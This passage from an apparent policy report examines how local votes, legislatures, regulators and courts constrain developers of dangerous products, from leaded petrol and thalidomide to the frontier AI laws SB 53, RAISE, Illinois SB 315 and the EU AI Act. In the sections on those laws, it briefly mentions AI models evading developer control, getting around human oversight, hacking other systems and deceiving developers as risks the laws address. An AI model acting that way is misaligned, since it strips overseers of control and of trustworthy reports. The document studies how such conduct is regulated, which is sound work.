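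Temporary bans, or moratoria, have also stopped little development despite their number. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports an October audit by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Of about 21 gigawatts planned in areas with a moratorium, the firm expected only 2.3 to be delayed. Most of the moratoria didn't cover the project's site, began after the permit was issued, or would end before the developer needed approval. The audit left out a statewide permit pause in Texas, which the state lifted two weeks after the election.

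### Fewer buildings, or the same buildings elsewhere?

Little direct evidence shows that the November votes have caused developers to relocate projects. Brad Tietz of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told WVXU in *Ohio's midterm elections pushed back on data centers* (2026) that he hoped Ohio would not go so far as to send developers to other states. The Cato Institute points to Google's $15 billion expansion in Malaysia as a sign of where building may go, but does not show that local bans caused it. Developers are still likely to relocate when one town rejects a project and the next has land and power.

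If enough places refuse data centres, developers may have nowhere convenient to build. Cleanview counts nine states, with 41% of planned capacity, whose governor or governor-elect has promised or imposed a pause. In Ohio, campaigners hope to hold a statewide vote in 2027 on banning facilities above 25 megawatts. One organiser estimated that they had about 150,000 signatures in mid-November, and they will probably need more than 459,000, according to WVXU's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026).

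Even broad pauses might reduce total computing power only slightly. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026) forecasts that pauses sustained for an extra year would leave the United States with about 170 gigawatts of data centres at the end of 2029 instead of 177. By Cleanview's count, developers started building 38 gigawatts in the past twelve months, so the seven-gigawatt difference equals about ten weeks of construction starts at that pace. Rystad expects most of the delayed capacity to be running by the end of 2030.

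A shortage of that size would do little to reduce the risks of AI models. A company short of computing power can cut back on cheaper services and keep training its most capable model. A model trained in Texas also works just as well for a user in Ohio. The bans depend on how much electricity a building draws, whatever its computers do, so the usual Ohio limit would block a 30-megawatt site that stores photographs but allow a 20-megawatt site that runs a dangerous model. Most voters were probably not trying to control models anyway. People told WVXU's reporter about electricity bills, noise, pollution and water.

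A large and lasting shortage could still slow AI development, and the delay may help if regulators or safety researchers use the time. But a delay alone doesn't require models to pass a test before release or let inspectors see how companies use them internally.

### Why software is harder to vote on

Local voters have several advantages when a technology requires a building. The building is within their jurisdiction and needs a permit that their officials can refuse. The plans become public before construction, which gives voters a deadline for acting, and the voters themselves will live with the noise. Federal support for the industry doesn't easily override these local powers. In an analysis reported by Fortune (2026) in August, Morgan Stanley identified the accumulation of local decisions as the main political limit on the building boom.

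A city that banned an AI model could stop its own offices from using it, but could not stop the developer from training it elsewhere or residents from accessing it online. If the developer uses the model only internally, the city may never learn that it exists. According to Cato, the data-centre measures were the closest AI came to being directly on the ballot in November 2026.

States can regulate software more easily, because they have authority over companies that do business with their residents. In 2018 California's legislature hurriedly passed a consumer privacy law after the property developer Alastair Mactaggart had qualified a stricter initiative for the ballot and offered to withdraw it. The threat of a direct vote prompted legislation, much as it had in 1976. In 2020 voters approved another privacy initiative, Proposition 24, with 56%. Companies can also use initiatives. On the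 same ballot, voters approved Proposition 22, on which Uber, Lyft and other firms spent about $200 million to exempt their drivers from a state employment law.

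## When have legislatures and regulators restrained private developers of dangerous products?

Local votes worked best against data centres where the developer needed a site and a permit. A drug or chemical reaches the public through thousands of shops, so people depend on legislators to write a law and regulators to apply it. Legislatures and regulators have stopped some dangerous products within weeks but left others on sale for decades after the first warnings.

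### Why legislatures tend to act late

The American political scientist James Q. Wilson, in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), explained much of the delay by asking who pays for a regulation and who benefits. Suppose a ban on the lung-scarring foam would cost its maker $30 million a year and save a million households $100 each in medical bills, more than three times the cost. The maker has good reason to spend millions fighting the ban, but no household would spend more than $100 supporting it, and most don't know they are at risk. Wilson called this pattern entrepreneurial politics, because such a law usually passes only when a legislator, campaigner or journalist takes up the cause.

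The firm's interest is just as strong once an agency starts applying the law. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain the regulation they want. Scholars call an agency captured when it serves the industry it regulates instead of the public. This can happen without bribery if the agency relies on the industry's data and meets its lobbyists every week while rarely hearing from anyone else.

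A sudden disaster can break a legislative deadlock by giving a bill's supporters a reason to demand a vote. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) uses the term "focusing event" for a sudden, rare and harmful event that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. A factory explosion qualifies, but a disease that appears ten years after exposure usually doesn't.

### From first warning to first limit

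The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a two-volume collection of case histories, documents many of these delays. The table uses its histories of lead and asbestos and adds two other chemical products.

| Product | First wide use | First credible warning | First lasting legal limit | Years from warning to limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol, US | 1925 | 1922 | 1973 | 51 |
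| Asbestos, UK | 1890s | 1898 | 1931 | 33 |
| Lead house paint, US | 19th century | 1914 | 1971, in federally aided housing | 57 |
| CFC aerosol sprays, US | 1950s | 1974 | 1978 | 4 |
| PFOA, US | 1950s | 1961, inside DuPont | 2024, in drinking water | 63 |

The delay between a warning and regulation depends heavily on which dates one picks. In *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, Needleman and Gee put the delay for leaded petrol at 50 to 70 years. They count from a 1925 warning to phase-outs that they date to the 1970s and mid-1980s, but those dates are at most 60 years apart.

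The 33-year delay before Britain regulated asbestos dust understates how slowly it restrained the industry. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that the dust was injuring workers' lungs. The first dust rules followed in 1931, but inspectors brought only two prosecutions under them before 1969, according to Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos*. Britain banned white asbestos, the last type still in use, in November 1999, 101 years after Deane's report (British Asbestos Newsletter, *Issue 36*, 1999).

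Lead paint fits Wilson's theory well. Many European countries and Australia banned it between 1909 and the 1930s, and Needleman and Gee note that they did so to protect painters. Painters shared a trade and could organise, unlike the toddlers who chewed painted cots. In the United States, a child's death from lead paint was reported in the medical literature in 1914, but the country did not ban the paint until the 1970s.

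DuPont made Teflon with PFOA, one of the long-lasting "forever chemicals" known as PFAS. The company's own toxicologist warned about PFOA in 1961, but outsiders learned of the danger only decades later. For most of the 63 years after the warning, regulators could not have acted on it because they had never seen it.

Four years after the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, the US government banned most uses of them in aerosol sprays. Manufacturers could switch cheaply to pumps and other propellants, and many customers had already stopped buying the sprays, so the ban probably caused only part of the decline in CFC sprays. Refrigerator makers had no such easy substitute and kept using CFCs for much longer.

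### Why leaded petrol came back in 1926

American authorities once stopped leaded petrol, before most drivers had used it. In 1924, General Motors, DuPont and Standard Oil created the Ethyl Corporation to make tetraethyl lead, a petrol additive that prevents engine knock. That October, five workers at a New Jersey plant died within days of each other, and another 35 had severe symptoms of lead poisoning. The press covered the deaths heavily, New York State banned the fuel, and the Surgeon General called a conference for May 1925. Ethyl then suspended sales while a committee of scientists investigated.

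At the conference, several physicians argued that the industry should have to prove the fuel safe. Ethyl's president, Frank Howard, replied that the country could not give up an "apparent gift of God" because some animals had died in experiments. Given seven months, the committee studied 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. Sales resumed after the committee found no good grounds for a ban, though it warned that longer exposure might prove harmful and urged further research.

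Regulatory capture helps to explain why the government then did little to restrain leaded petrol. The Bureau of Mines had already tested the additive on animals with General Motors' money, and had agreed to submit drafts to Ethyl for "comments, criticism and approval". The Public Health Service never carried out the long-term studies that the committee wanted, so manufacturers funded all the research for the next 40 years. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Ethyl's competitors to stop criticising leaded petrol, on the ground that it was entirely safe for the public.

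By the time the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued its first limits on lead in petrol in 1973, carmakers needed unleaded petrol because lead ruins the platinum in catalytic converters. The EPA also acted on health grounds, and the Oxford Lead Symposium recounts that industry fought the rules up to the Supreme Court and lost. The EPA did constrain the makers of the lead additive, but it might have acted later without the converters.

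### How drug makers came to need permission

In 1933 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked Congress to replace the weak drug law of 1906. The bill spent five years in Congress, according to the FDA's *Milestones US Food and Drug Law History*. In the meantime, a company could legally sell a new drug without testing whether it was poisonous.

In 1937, the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug. Its chief chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). The firm checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell, then sent out 633 shipments. More than a hundred people died, many of them children with sore throats. The FDA's chronology gives 107 deaths, and the journal article *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal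 Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* gives 105.

The FDA could seize the drug only because of its name. "Elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not, so the agency could charge Massengill with misbranding. If the firm had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no legal power to recover it. Nearly all of the agency's 239 inspectors and chemists joined the search, and they retrieved all but about 5.9 of the 240 gallons. If the whole batch had killed at the same rate per gallon as the unretrieved part, about 4,300 people would have died.

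Congress passed the stalled bill in June 1938, adding a requirement that manufacturers give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. The deaths at the lead plant in 1924 had led to no such law. One likely reason for the difference is that a bill was already waiting in 1938. The cause of the drug deaths was also beyond dispute within days, and Massengill could not blame the dead children for carelessness the way the lead companies had blamed their workers.

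### Frances Kelsey and thalidomide

In September 1960 the drug company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in many countries prescribed for morning sickness. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and physician who had joined the agency the month before. Her supervisors thought it would be "a very easy one", she recalled in a memoir quoted in WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024).

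The 1938 Act gave Kelsey less power than a modern drug reviewer has. According to Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA*, a drug was approved automatically if the FDA raised no objection within 60 days. But a reviewer could declare an application incomplete, and the company then had to submit more evidence and restart the 60 days. Kelsey did this repeatedly. UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* reports that she objected to Merrell offering anecdotes instead of clinical data, and held out while one of its executives pressed her with calls, letters and visits. When she learned that long use of thalidomide could damage patients' nerves, she also asked what it might do to a foetus.

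To withhold approval of thalidomide, Kelsey only had to find Merrell's evidence inadequate. She did not have to show that the drug caused birth defects, which no regulator knew for most of her review. In late 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe malformations, and Merrell withdrew its application.

WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) counts more than 2,500 affected babies in Germany and 17 in the United States. West Germany had about 55 million people and the United States about 180 million, so at the German rate the United States would have had roughly 8,000 cases. Some of the 17 resulted from a gap in the Act, which let Merrell give doctors millions of tablets as an experimental drug.

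The US Food and Drug Administration clearly constrained Merrell by withholding approval of thalidomide, because the company was eager to sell the drug and did sell it in Canada. Canadian regulators could also demand evidence of safety before a sale, but they allowed thalidomide onto the market in 1961. The power to refuse approval therefore restrained Merrell only where a reviewer was willing to use it.

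The near miss also changed the law. Senator Estes Kefauver's drug bill had been struggling in Congress until newspapers reported Kelsey's role in blocking thalidomide in July 1962. President Kennedy signed it that October. Manufacturers now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and they could not sell it until the FDA actively approved it. Voters rarely see the harm that prevention spares them, but in this case they could see it in Europe. The harm to patients who have to wait for useful drugs is much harder to see.

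### Why the EPA could not ban asbestos

In 1976, Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act, which left about 62,000 existing industrial chemicals on the market and let the EPA restrict one only after finding that it posed an "unreasonable risk". Even then, the agency had to use the "least burdensome" measure that would give adequate protection. Rothschild (2024) writes that companies and regulators have never tested the vast majority of chemicals for safety.

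Asbestos should have been the easiest product to restrict. The EPA began work on a rule in 1979, reviewed over a hundred studies, held public hearings and in 1989 ordered a staged ban on almost all asbestos products. According to Nakayama (1992), this was the first time the agency had used the Toxic Substances Control Act to ban a material comprehensively across several industries. The EPA estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 after discounting future benefits, and cost $450 million to $800 million. That is $2.2 million to $5.4 million per life saved.

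Asbestos companies and their allies sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out most of the EPA's asbestos ban. The court accepted that asbestos was toxic. It objected mainly that the EPA had compared a complete ban only with no further regulation. To justify a ban, the court said, the agency had to start with the mildest option, such as warning labels, work out the costs and benefits of each stricter option in turn, and show that nothing less than a ban was adequate.

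Some of the court's other criticisms were fair. The EPA had refused to consider the dangers of substitutes, several of which were known carcinogens, and had revealed part of its method only after the hearings closed. The average cost per life saved also hid large differences between products. Banning asbestos pipe would have saved about three lives at $43 million to $76 million each. But the EPA had counted only lives saved by the year 2000, and the court pointed out that a twenty-year-old starting work in 1991 would still be at risk more than thirty years after that cut-off. Including lives saved after 2000 might have made the ban look much better.

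On reconsideration, the Fifth Circuit let the ban stand for products that nobody was making, importing or processing when the EPA issued it. The agency could therefore keep abandoned products off the market but could not stop firms from selling current ones. Rothschild calls the Act a "dead letter" after the ruling because the EPA stopped trying to use it to ban existing chemicals. The agency had spent ten years on one of the best-documented carcinogens and lost, so it had little reason to expect to succeed with a less well-documented one.

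### Asbestos since 2016

Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016. In March 2024 the EPA banned several uses of white asbestos, the only type American companies still imported, with deadlines spread over several years. After a change of administration, the agency considered weakening the rule but dropped the plan in July 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *EPA Backs Off Plan to Revamp Chrysotile Asbestos Phase Out Rule* (2025) reported.

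Industry groups then argued in court that the rule went too far, while unions and health organisations argued that it did not go far enough. The Fifth Circuit dismissed all the challenges in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* on 19 November 2026. The trade associations had not shown in time that the rule injured any particular member, and the other groups had not shown a concrete and imminent injury, so none had standing. The ban remains in force, 128 years after Deane's report, but the court did not decide whether it is lawful.

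A ruling two months earlier suggests that it could be vulnerable if a better-prepared company sues over its enforcement. On 15 September, a different panel of the same court struck down the EPA's rule on methylene chloride, a solvent, after a ten-year regulatory process. The panel found that the EPA had exceeded its authority and lacked sufficient evidence. National Law Review's *What's Next for the Future of TSCA* describes the decision as the first substantive interpretation of the rewritten provisions by a federal court. The panel's reading binds only courts in the Fifth Circuit, but the EPA must still persuade judges before it can keep a dangerous chemical off the market.

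### The suspension of Cruise

California stopped a dangerous product much faster in 2023. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco under permits from two state agencies, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the Public Utilities Commission. On 2 October one of its cars seriously injured a pedestrian. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment 22 days later.

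The California DMV suspended Cruise's permission to run cars without drivers, mainly because, it said, the cars were not safe for public operation and the company had misrepresented safety information (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Cruise had failed to disclose the full details of a collision, according to KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* (2023). The suspension took effect immediately and had no end date. Cruise had to satisfy the DMV before its cars could return without drivers, though it could still test them with a person at the wheel.

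The DMV could order the suspension without a new law or a court's approval because Cruise already depended on its permission. The suspension clearly constrained Cruise in the following months. It is less clear how much it contributed to General Motors' decision in December 2024 to stop funding the robotaxi business, since GM also cited the cost and growing competition.

However, the permits had not prevented the accident. The Public Utilities Commission had allowed robotaxis to expand across San Francisco only that August. The city had asked the commission to set safety requirements first, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023).

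### What separates fast stops from slow ones

Famous cases are a biased sample. The European Environment Agency acknowledges that most of its cases are "false negatives", in which people gave early warnings and governments took no preventive action. Historians write less about false alarms, or about products that companies quietly dropped after a regulator questioned them. The delays in the table therefore cannot show how long governments usually take to act. To estimate that, researchers would need to list all the warnings experts gave in a given year and follow each one, including those that proved wrong.

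The lead committee in 1926 and Kelsey in 1960 both faced a product whose long-term effects nobody had studied properly, and neither could show that it was harmful. Sales of leaded petrol therefore resumed, but the law let Kelsey withhold approval of thalidomide until the company showed it was safe. The cases also differ in that Ethyl had persuaded many people that the economy needed its fuel, while thalidomide was one of many sedatives. Even so, the burden of proof probably explains much of the difference in outcome.

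Whether a product needs approval before sale affects who loses money from delay. Merrell lost sales of thalidomide every month that Frances Kelsey of the FDA withheld approval, so the company had a reason to produce better data. Asbestos companies kept selling while the EPA gathered evidence, so they benefited from a long dispute.

The size of the established market matters too. Cruise was one company with a few hundred cars, whereas asbestos was in pipes, brakes and buildings across the country. But the CFC ban shows that governments can quickly restrict a widely used product, even without a licensing system, if manufacturers have a cheap alternative.

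## What have legislatures made frontier AI developers do so far?

Legislatures in the United States and the European Union have required frontier AI developers to explain how they manage severe risks, follow their own plans for doing so, and tell the authorities when something goes badly wrong. No law in either place requires developers to get approval before they release a model, whereas an American drug company needs the FDA's approval before it sells a new drug.

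Three American states and the EU have passed laws regulating frontier AI developers. California's SB 53 was the first state law. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, repeat most of its definitions almost word for word, so all three laws cover largely the same companies. The EU's AI Act covers far more than frontier models, but it sets duties for general-purpose models and heavier ones for those that pose "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models.

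| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same as California | Same as California | Any general-purpose model on the EU market; heavier duties for systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | Same as California, but incidents within 72 hours; register with the state | Same as New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Document the model; for systemic risk, also test it, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents |
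| Who sees the information | The public, with redactions; a state emergency office sees incident reports and summaries on internal use | The public, with redactions; an office in the Department of Financial Services sees the rest | The public, with redactions; the state emergency agency sees the rest, and the attorney general sees incident reports | The EU's AI Office and national authorities; firms building on the model get technical details, and the public gets a summary of the training data |
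| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Covers internal deployment? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably, for systemic-risk models |
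| Can an official halt a model? | No | No | No | The Commission can request withdrawal and fine a company that refuses |

### How a company's own plan becomes binding

SB 53 concerns catastrophic risk, which the text in AGORA's archive defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

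A large developer must publish a framework describing how it decides whether a model could pose such a risk and what it does if so. The law lets the company choose its own danger thresholds and safeguards but requires it to follow its published framework, and California can seek a penalty if it doesn't.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework not to release any model that could guide a beginner through making a nerve agent until outside testers have tried and failed to get instructions from it. Releasing such a model without the tests would break the law. But the developer could first delete the promise, then release the model, and explain the change within 30 days. Developers therefore have a reason to keep their promises but also to promise little. New York's law is somewhat stricter because it requires a framework to describe the company's methods "in detail".

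A large developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments before or at the same time as each release. Publishing them at release gives officials no time to object beforehand. The American drug law of 1938, though weak, gave the FDA 60 days to object to a new drug.

The duty to report incidents is narrow too. A developer would have to report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) only if it led to death, injury or a catastrophe as the law defines it. The developer probably wouldn't have to report a model breaking into another company's computers either, unless the model caused harm on that scale or deceived the developer in a way that materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

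### What the state learns about internal use

Unusually, all three state laws apply to models that a developer uses only inside the company. The developer's framework must cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. All three states also require large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of these risks, normally every three months. A developer can set a different "reasonable schedule" itself in California, but in New York and Illinois the state must agree to it.

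Officials still depend on the company's account of its own assessments. These laws give them no right to inspect the systems. The summaries are also exempt from public-records laws, so journalists and outside researchers can't check them.

SB 53 also forbids developers from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the state attorney general. The new protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents, but California's general whistleblower law still protects others who report violations.

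It is less clear whether EU law covers a frontier model that never leaves the company. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes an exemption for models used purely for internal processes, but the exemption does not extend to models with systemic risk. Article 55 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, also requires providers to assess risks from developing such a model as well as from selling or using it. The Act therefore probably covers an internal frontier model, but a developer could argue that it never placed the model on the European market.

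### What officials can do about a dangerous model

Under California's SB 53, only the attorney general can seek a penalty, by bringing a civil suit. The law gives no official the power to stop a release or order a model offline.

In New York and Illinois, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. This requirement is weaker than a safety licence because the statement mostly lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and neither law makes filing it depend on the model's safety. Failure to file costs $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, on top of any unpaid fees.

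The fines are small for these companies. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million, the maximum California fine, about every 26 minutes. A new model that added 1% to that revenue would bring in the same amount in under two days. An attorney general could allege several violations, and bad publicity might cost more than the fine. Even so, the direct penalty would rarely be a good reason to hold back a valuable model.

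The EU can impose much larger fines, which at 3% of turnover would be $600 million for the same developer. According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, which reproduces the Act as amended in July 2026, the Commission may "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine. The Commission can also ask for documents and evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary, according to its summaries of *Article 91* and *Article 92*. European law comes closest to meeting all four conditions for constraint, because officials can investigate without relying entirely on the company, seek a model's withdrawal, and impose a fine that a large developer would notice.

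### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In August 2024 California's legislature passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

Under SB 1047, a developer would have needed the ability to shut a model down completely before starting to train it. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage. Independent auditors would have checked its compliance every year. The attorney general could have asked a court to order a developer to stop. If a violation caused serious harm, the attorney general could also have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the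 model, or 30% for a repeat violation.

Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous. He also thought it imposed strict standards without considering whether a model was used in a risky setting.

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts for a report. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, the report's emphasis on transparency may have given Wiener the "green light" to add similar requirements to SB 53 in July 2025. After further amendments in September, the state Senate approved the final version 29 to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

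The main difference between the two bills is that SB 1047 could have stopped a release, while SB 53 mostly requires the developer to describe it. SB 53 dropped SB 1047's shutdown requirement, its ban on unreasonably risky releases, its audits and the power to seek a court order against a release. It kept whistleblower protections and plans for a public computing cluster. It also kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, even though Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for targeting large models. His stated objection therefore can't fully explain why he accepted SB 53 but not SB 1047.

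### Weaker penalties in New York, an audit in Illinois

New York's bill lost its strongest provision in much the same way. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* reports that the version the legislature passed in 2025 barred a developer from releasing a model that the developer itself judged to create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law has no such ban. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%. They had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one. The New York Law Journal (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul pressed for the lower amounts. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026.

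Illinois then adopted one of the provisions that California had dropped. From 2028, its law requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a significant step beyond the other two states. The bill passed the state Senate by 52 to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Before passing it, legislators postponed the audits by a year and ruled out private lawsuits under the act.

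The auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the findings. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and for security reasons it can stop the auditor from taking notes or copying documents. The auditor sees unredacted material, while the state is entitled only to a redacted report.

Such an audit tests whether a company follows the law and its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily even if its model were dangerous. Companies might also struggle to find a suitable auditor. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, and that safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence the act requires.

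### Who gets to make the rules

Congress has passed no comparable law. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a government review of new frontier models, but the review is voluntary, according to Latham & Watkins. The main dispute in Washington has been whether states should be allowed to regulate AI at all.

In 2025 the president's budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1 (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The vote was an unusually clear defeat for an idea the industry wanted. But senators could oppose a blanket ban for many reasons, including child safety or states' rights, so the vote did not show that all 99 supported any particular safety law.

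Trump pursued the same aim without Congress through Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025. It told the Justice Department to set up a team that would fight state AI laws in court. It also made any state whose AI laws were "onerous" ineligible for some federal broadband money. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the order's effect depends on winning lawsuits or persuading states to back down. Hochul signed the RAISE Act later that month. *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the act as the first major state AI legislation to pass despite the order.

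Utah did not pass its frontier AI bill. HB 286, proposed by State Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican who had worked at Google, used the same computing threshold as California's law. It would have required large developers to publish a safety plan, report incidents within 15 days, and publish a child-protection plan for popular chatbots that minors might use. On 12 February 2026, the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate.

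The letter probably mattered, because the bill had support in the House committee and the president's party controlled the legislature. Still, bills fail for many reasons, and Fiefia himself withdrew this one (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He plans to bring it back. In June he beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote, so opposing the White House on AI evidently did not end his political career.

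### One rule or fifty?

Technology companies argue that they can't sensibly follow different rules in each state. Their trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. At the panel Keith covered, CCIA president Matt Schruers said that states may define AI products differently, and that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the data they can use to do it. He said the costs fall hardest on small businesses, some of which may leave states where compliance is too difficult.

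CCIA also estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue its economist expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, so it is a poor guide to what differing state rules cost.

Fiefia replied that states act because Congress has not, and that they can try different approaches for Congress to learn from. He accepted a federal role in catastrophic risks that cross state lines but opposed broad preemption, even for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI". Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, said Congress should identify the strongest state protections and match them.

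The industry's complaint is fairly strong for AI law in general, but much weaker for the frontier laws. California, New York and Illinois use the same thresholds and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. Where they differ, a company can usually satisfy all three by following the strictest, for example by reporting every incident within 72 hours. Most of their duties don't apply to companies with revenue below $500 million. A state may also let developers meet some or all of its requirements by following an equivalent federal standard, if one appears. The cost could still grow if more states add conflicting demands.

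Some states also limit local regulation of frontier AI. California's SB 53 overrides city and county rules adopted since January 2025 that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state, though its towns can still restrict data centres.

An outright ban on state frontier AI laws looks less likely after the Democrats' victory in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democratic co-author of the FRONTIER Act, the main House bill on the subject, is rewriting it to override only weaker state laws.

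### Enforcement so far

Only California could have enforced one of these laws by the end of 2026, because the other two states' laws had not yet taken effect. A penalty would require a public lawsuit, but much of what happens before that is confidential. From 1 January 2027, the state's emergency office must publish a yearly summary of incidents, without naming companies. Until the first summary is published, outsiders can't tell whether developers have reported many incidents or none.

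The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. Models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Companies that build products on another firm's model can now ask the Commission to act, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel downstream providers using general purpose AI models*. The Commission may begin with a "structured dialogue" and make a company's promises binding, so its early work may produce no fines. A fine or recall within four months would have been remarkably fast, so the lack of a well-known one by early December is weak evidence about the Commission's willingness to act.

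The EU has delayed other parts of the Act. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These systems include software for hiring and credit decisions. The European Commission justified the proposal by citing implementation problems that emerged in consultations during 2025. The delay does not apply to general-purpose models, but it may lead developers to expect the EU to relax other rules too.

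### Has any of these laws changed a release?

No one has yet shown that any of these laws made a developer delay, change or withhold a model. California's legislature found that the major developers had already adopted frontier AI frameworks voluntarily, and New York's law repeats the finding. Latham & Watkins told clients that developers already prepared for the California and New York laws would need no significant new spending to comply with Illinois's law for more than a year. As with treaties, good compliance would therefore be weak evidence that the laws had changed developers' behavior.

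The best examples of European regulation affecting releases involve privacy law. In 2023 OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy for about four weeks after the country's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold an upcoming model from the EU because of regulatory uncertainty. Its main dispute with regulators concerned training on Europeans' personal data, and the AI Act's duties for such models had not yet taken effect.

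The frontier laws may already have changed what companies disclose. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries about internal use that the public never sees. Its drafters were concerned that some companies' voluntary reports were inconsistent or insufficient. A developer might also run another test or postpone a release because it fears breaking its published framework, and outsiders would be unlikely to notice.

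Researchers could get better evidence by comparing developers that published detailed frameworks before 2026 with those that published little. If SB 53 had an effect, the second group's reports should have improved more than the first group's after 1 January 2026. To show that the law restrained a model's release, researchers would also need internal plans or testimony about what the company would otherwise have released, and when.

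## Can courts stop a deployment before harm occurs?

The frontier AI laws give no American official the power to halt a model, but a judge may already have that power. A court can issue an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it, before anyone has been harmed. A company that disobeys is in contempt of court and can face fines that grow every day until it complies. If a plaintiff can persuade a judge to grant one, an injunction can therefore restrain even a developer rich enough to ignore a million-dollar penalty.

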